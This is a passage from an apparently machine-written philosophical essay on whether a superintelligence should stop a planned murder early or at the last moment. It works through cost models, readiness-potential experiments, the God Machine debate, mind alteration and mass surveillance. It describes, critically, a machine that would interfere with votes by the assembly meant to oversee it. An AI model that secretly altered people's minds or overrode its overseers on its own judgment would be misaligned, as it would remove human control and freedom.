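| Player presses while the light is green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Player presses after the light turns red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Player starts to move but stops before pressing | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
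| Light turns red and the player doesn't move | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Before the last stage, the researchers told the players about the program and asked them to be unpredictable, but this made no measurable difference.

Players hardly ever moved if the light had turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active. If it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. When a player didn't move at all, the program may have raised a false alarm. But some of these cases showed a different brain signal that also accompanies preparation for movement, so at least some players had probably begun to prepare and then cancelled.

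Other methods give slightly different results. *Probing for Intentions* reports an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett that the point of no return is about 130 milliseconds before the action. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people could stop a movement they had partly begun as long as the force they applied had not changed beyond a certain threshold.

A superintelligence that stopped Doyle as soon as it saw a readiness potential would therefore sometimes stop him when he was about to stop himself. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which summarises the duel, adds that the point of no return probably varies between attempts, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a person has passed it in a given attempt. It concludes that such signals should not trigger any critical action, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

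Pressing a button in a game is also very different from killing someone. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites recent experiments suggesting that the readiness potential seen before arbitrary choices is missing before more deliberate ones. Doyle has been deliberating for three weeks, so his brain might give no such warning. The experiment is still useful for the last stage of his act, because pulling a trigger is a bodily movement however long he has deliberated, and a person needs some time to cancel any movement.

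The device in the pistol responds to the trigger, so it doesn't have to find the point of no return in Doyle's brain. If a pull takes a tenth of a second, the device can block the shot halfway through the pull. Doyle could hardly have changed his mind in the remaining 50 milliseconds, since people take about 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal. The device therefore leaves him practically every chance to refrain that he would have had without it.

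### The cost of waiting for a fast intervener

In the original cost model, the burden of late action on Doyle, *c*, was 20 and its failure rate, *f*, was 0.02. Suppose speed reduces *c* to 2, the same as the burden of an early talk, and *f* to 0.0001. The harm *H* is still 1,000, so the expected loss from waiting is *p*(2 + 0.1) = 2.1*p*. The expected loss from acting early is still 2 + 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

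*p* = 52 / 52.1, or about 0.998.

Early action was better with slow officers whenever *p* was above 0.58. With the fast intervener, it is better only when the chance that Doyle would refrain is below about one in 500, and even then the advantage is tiny.

| | Acting early | Waiting, slow intervener | Waiting, fast intervener |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 27 | 20 | 1.05 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 1.89 |
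| *p* = 1 | 2 | 40 | 2.1 |

The table shows the effects of accuracy and speed separately. As a forecast that Doyle will shoot becomes more certain, waiting brings less benefit, because there is less chance of sparing a man who would have gone home. Greater speed reduces what an intervener loses by waiting, and if it loses almost nothing, it doesn't matter that it also learns nothing.

This works only if late action is both gentle and reliable. If *c* falls to 2 but officers still fail 2% of the time, the break-even probability rises only from 0.58 to 0.72. If officers almost never fail but the arrest is as violent as before, the probability rises to 0.74.

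When the forecast is certain and the intervener is fast, acting early is better by 0.1 units, all of which is Pruitt's remaining risk of death. Smilansky's view that we should respect a person's chance to refrain can now justify waiting even if closing Doyle's choice wrongs him only slightly. The wrong has to count for more than 0.1 units, whereas with slow officers it had to count for at least 38. Someone who thinks closing the choice doesn't wrong Doyle at all should still act early, for Pruitt's sake.

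Speed can also make early detention unnecessary, if a blocked pistol protects Pruitt as well as a month in a cell would.

But setting *c* to 2 assumes that nothing else happens to Doyle after the pistol fails. In most legal systems he would go to prison for attempted murder, whereas a successful talk on day 8 would have kept him from committing a crime. If prison counts as a burden of 100, the break-even probability drops to about 0.35, and early action is again better over most of the range. A retributivist might leave out that burden because Doyle deserves it, but someone who mainly wants things to go well for both men must count it, and has a strong reason to warn Doyle before he reaches the door.

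### Objects, brains and reasons

A superintelligence could stop Doyle by acting on an object, acting on his brain, or giving him reasons. Greater speed helps much more with objects and brains than with reasons.

| Means | Example | Shortest lead time | What it leaves to Doyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an object | Blocking the firing pin | Milliseconds | His body, his mind and his decision |
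| Acting on the brain | Making him change his mind | Perhaps milliseconds | His body |
| Giving reasons | A call from his sister | Minutes to weeks | Everything, including the decision |

A superintelligence might need only a microsecond to work out the best thing to say to Doyle, but he would still have to listen to it. People speak about 150 words a minute, so he could hear two or three words during his last second at the door. He would need longer to understand an argument, and perhaps days to stop hating Pruitt. Persuasion therefore takes as long as the listener needs, however fast the persuader is, so a system that prefers to reason with people still has to start early.

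A shouted order is somewhere in between. It can arrive in time, and like the red light in the duel, it relies on Doyle's ability to stop himself. But unlike the players in the duel, Doyle hasn't agreed to obey the signal.

Blocking the pistol is gentle partly because a firing pin weighs only a few grams. If Doyle had a knife, there would be no such part to block. His hand might be moving at 3 metres per second, and stopping it within 5 centimetres would require a deceleration of about nine times gravity, which could injure him. Putting a shield in front of Pruitt in time, if that were possible, would be gentler.

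Changing Doyle's mind wouldn't injure his body, but gentle means have to leave the mind intact too. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to distinguish freedom of action from freedom of choice. In the novel, doctors condition Alex, a violent young man, to feel sick whenever he starts to intend violence. He can still choose violence but can't carry it out, so the treatment limits his freedom of action. A treatment that altered his motives so that he never chose violence would limit his freedom of choice. Pugh reports that Christoph Bublitz considers it right to stop a murder by restricting what the murderer can do, but deeply problematic to interfere with his freedom to choose.

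Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, also distinguishes giving someone reasons from manipulating his brain. Anyone who gives reasons has to be ready to defend them, and may turn out to be wrong. Doyle's sister, for example, might learn from him that Pruitt really did steal the money. Someone who manipulates a brain treats the person as an object, and the only test is whether the manipulation works. Sparrow thinks this reduces the person's freedom even if education would have changed the brain in exactly the same way.

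Blocking the pistol doesn't give Doyle reasons either. But it doesn't replace his desires with someone else's, and afterwards he can still think about what he tried to do and why. That seems a good reason to act on the object rather than on Doyle whenever doing so will protect Pruitt equally well.

### The God Machine

The best-known example of acting on the brain at the last moment is the God Machine, a thought experiment in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson 2012). *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It prevents only grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget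 the idea. It leaves petty thieves and tax evaders alone, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

A machine that took a few milliseconds would work as well as one that took nanoseconds, because a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Whether the machine acts before or after the decision matters more. If it acts just before, it takes away a choice that may still have been open. If it acts just after, it erases a choice Doyle has already made. He goes home believing that he changed his own mind about shooting Pruitt, so he can neither regret his decision nor learn from it.

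The philosopher John Harris makes the main objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He cites a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who can't fall are not free, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He would rather improve people's morals by educating them and making them better at reasoning.

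Persson and Savulescu reply with a version of Frankfurt's case. They argue that if a person decides to do the right thing for his own reasons and the machine never has to act, he deserves as much praise as anyone else. Harris had compared such a person to someone who can't leave a room because the door is locked, but doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu answer that if he decides to stay, he still stays freely.

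In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answers that people can lose a freedom without ever testing it. Suppose the government secretly cancels a woman's passport. She never tries to travel, but she was proud of being able to, and now she can't. Or suppose a seriously ill man keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case his life becomes unbearable, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills. Even if he dies without ever reaching for them, the machine has taken away his option of ending his life.

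These examples show that an unused option can be worth having. But a person may have a right to travel abroad and, many people think, to end their own life, whereas Doyle has no right to shoot Pruitt. Persson and Savulescu similarly hold that autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their earlier paper's claim that any loss of freedom would be outweighed because nobody would suffer from serious crimes. They also point out that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that the machine restricts them far less than slavery, to which Harris had compared it.

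Harris's examples are more troubling for quiet precautions. A superintelligence might disable Doyle's pistol during his drive and restore it if he turned back, without his ever knowing. But if a stranger attacked him on the way, he could not use it to defend himself. Blocking only the shot at Pruitt avoids this problem, and a fast enough system does not need to disable the pistol earlier.

Sparrow objects to the machine's power even when the machine isn't using it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit about a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a machine that can change a murderer's mind can change anyone's mind about anything, so everyone is at its mercy.

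Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine regularly and decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If members were about to vote to change this, the machine would interfere with their decision. That may protect people from a murderous majority, but it makes the objection about power worse, because the machine would partly control the assembly that is supposed to oversee it.

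Acting at a different time doesn't answer Sparrow's objection. A superintelligence that could change minds on day 30 would have the same power on day 8, even if it only ever telephoned people. Limiting what the system can do would help more. A device that can only block a firing pin can't make anyone vote differently, though a government that controlled every such device could still disarm its opponents.

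### If every grave attempt fails

Religious philosophers have long asked why a good and all-powerful God doesn't prevent atrocities. The usual answer, the free will defence, is that God permits evil acts because the value of the freedom to commit them outweighs the harm. Tom Douglas connects this defence to the debate about moral enhancement in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*.

The political philosopher James Sterba rejects that defence in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019). He argues that a good God would leave people free to imagine, intend and even begin horrendous acts, but would block the consequences for the victims. He compares God to a just state, which restricts wrongdoers to protect their victims' more important freedoms but doesn't try to stop every minor wrong.

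The God Machine would make Doyle decide against shooting or forget his decision. Under Sterba's proposal, he would decide, pull the trigger and find that nothing happened. That looks much better for anyone who values Doyle's freedom of choice. It doesn't satisfy Harris, at least as Pugh reads him, because Harris thinks moral agency requires our decisions to make a difference to the world. Pruitt would survive whatever Doyle decided, so Doyle's decision to spare him would make no difference.

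A further difficulty arises once people know that grave attempts always fail. Aristotle, whom Pugh discusses, held that we can choose only what we believe to be in our power. A man who knows that no pistol will ever fire at a person can wish Pruitt dead and pull the trigger as a gesture, but he can't seriously decide to kill him that way. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, by Garry Young, raises a related problem about praise. We can praise people for refraining from murder today partly because they know they could commit it. If everyone knew that the machine would stop them, their refraining would give us very little reason to praise them.

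Waiting until the last moment preserves a real choice about murder only while the person believes he might succeed. Keeping the system secret would be impractical, because hundreds of thousands of would-be killers a year would find that their weapons had failed. Secrecy would also mean deceiving everyone about what they can do.

People would seem to lose little by knowing. They could still choose whether to hate, forgive, insult or cheat one another, and whether to help. Doyle could still decide to stop wanting Pruitt dead, which may be better evidence of his character than whether he pulls a trigger. Few people think bank vaults take away a valuable freedom to rob banks, even though vaults make honesty slightly easier. People who have never wanted to kill anyone would hardly notice the change.

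Bystanders might lose more, because if a superintelligence stops every murder, Doyle's sister has less reason to ring him. Sterba suggests that when people fail to help, God could prevent the horrendous consequence but allow a smaller harm, so that they would still have a reason to act. A superintelligence should not copy this, because it would be letting Pruitt get hurt to improve his neighbours' characters. Doyle's sister has a good enough reason to call anyway, since blocking the pistol saves Pruitt's life but her brother still wants to kill him.

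### Harms without a clear last moment

The timing rule only works when a harm happens at a clear time, and some harms don't. Suppose a woman puts a little arsenic in her husband's tea every morning. No single cup is enough to kill him, but after some weeks the damage is permanent. A system that waited for the fatal cup would let him suffer for weeks, so it has to treat every cup as a harm and replace the tea each time. Stalking and domestic abuse are harder cases, because the harm builds up from many acts that may look trivial on their own.

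With a pathogen, the system has to act before the release, long before most of the harm occurs. If the number of infections doubles every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month, and even a machine that reacts within a millisecond can't then undo the release.

Even a very reliable late rescue may not be good enough here. If a release would kill a million people and each death counts as 1,000, *H* is a billion. A rescue that fails once in 10,000 times adds an expected loss of 100,000 to waiting, so early action is better if the probability of a release is above about one in 1,900. For harms on that scale, a superintelligence should act early, however fast it is.

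### Many attempts at once, and shared failures

The world's 450,000 homicides a year average less than one a minute. If each rescue took two seconds, a single rescuer that could be everywhere would be idle about 97% of the time. Attempts would outnumber today's deaths, but the main concern is sudden peaks. A war or a coordinated attack could produce thousands of attempts within the same second, and attackers might add fake ones to overload the system. Acting early lets the rescuer spread the work over weeks instead of doing it all when the attackers choose.

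The failure rate of 0.0001 also doesn't show whether devices fail independently or all at once. If failures are independent, 450,000 attempts a year lead to about 45 deaths, compared with 9,000 when officers fail 2% of the time. But a software fault might disable every device at once. If that happened for one year in ten thousand, the average would still be 45 deaths a year, but all 450,000 victims would die in a single year.

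Always waiting makes such a failure worse, because the people who are stopped may still want to kill. If everyone stopped in the past month tried again on the day the system failed, there would be about 37,000 extra attempts. An early conversation protects against this, since a man who has made peace with Pruitt is no threat even during a power cut. If early conversations fail one time in ten, late rescues fail one time in ten thousand, and the failures are independent, one attempt in 100,000 gets past both.

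Late rescue has the advantage that testers can check it without putting anyone at risk. To be 95% confident that a device fails no more than once in ten thousand times, they need about 30,000 test shots at dummies without a failure. Nobody can check a forecast of murder that way. But testers learn little from these shots about a fault that has not occurred yet, or about an attacker who studies the device and finds a way round it.

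### The victim at the door

So far the loss from a late rescue has included Pruitt's risk of death but not his fear. If Doyle points a pistol at him for a second before it fails, Pruitt may remember that second for the rest of his life. Adding 5 units for this raises the loss to 7.1 and lowers the break-even probability from 0.998 to 0.91.

Young notes that a victim who knew about the God Machine might have no reason to be afraid, or might feel only what people feel on a rollercoaster. That seems to underestimate how frightened people would be with a gun pointed at them. He adds that the victim would still learn that someone wants to murder him, which would change his relationship with that person, so stopping the plan earlier may be better. A talk on day 8 could spare Pruitt from ever finding out. However, he might want to know that his former partner is dangerous, and the early talk would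 protect his peace of mind partly by keeping that from him.

### Surveillance and physical reach

A late rescue needs equipment already in place beside the victim, whereas an early phone call can come from anywhere. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers only 5 metres in a tenth of a second. To protect Pruitt from every weapon at every moment, the system would have to keep machines within a few metres of him, and of everyone else, wherever they went, unless it could build the protection into the weapons. Putting devices in pistols is feasible in principle, but it is hard to imagine them in every kitchen knife, car and staircase.

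The machines also have to watch people. Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine would know everything in everyone's mind, and reply that believers never complain of God violating their privacy. They also suggest there may be no right to privacy. But believers trust God never to misuse what he knows, while Persson and Savulescu concede that a machine might malfunction, and a government could take control of it. These are good reasons to object to being watched by a machine, and they don't apply to a perfect being.

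Even a slight dislike of being watched would matter, because so many people would share it. If a forecaster wrongly flags one innocent person in a million, acting early would wrong about 8,000 innocent people a year and do 52 units of harm to each. Waiting avoids that harm but adds 0.1 units for each of the roughly 450,000 killers, so it reduces total harm by about 371,000 units. That is about 0.00005 units for each of eight billion people. If an afternoon of mediation counts as 2 units, this equals about a third of a second of mediation. If the extra surveillance bothers the average person more than that in a year, waiting does more harm than acting early.

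This comparison counts only surveillance that early action would not need. A forecaster that is nearly certain on day 8 probably has to read messages, follow people's movements and perhaps monitor their brains. A device that blocks a firing pin needs to detect only that the trigger is moving and that someone is in front of the barrel. It could process the data inside the pistol, send none of it to anyone and delete it at once. A late rescue of that kind might invade people's privacy much less than an accurate early forecast. The God Machine would invade it at least as much as the forecast.

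Forecasts could also reduce the number of rescue machines needed. If the system placed them only near people it had flagged, it would have to cover about one person in 17,000. But it would not stop the 450 killers a year it failed to flag, and it would still have to watch everyone else closely enough to decide whom to flag.
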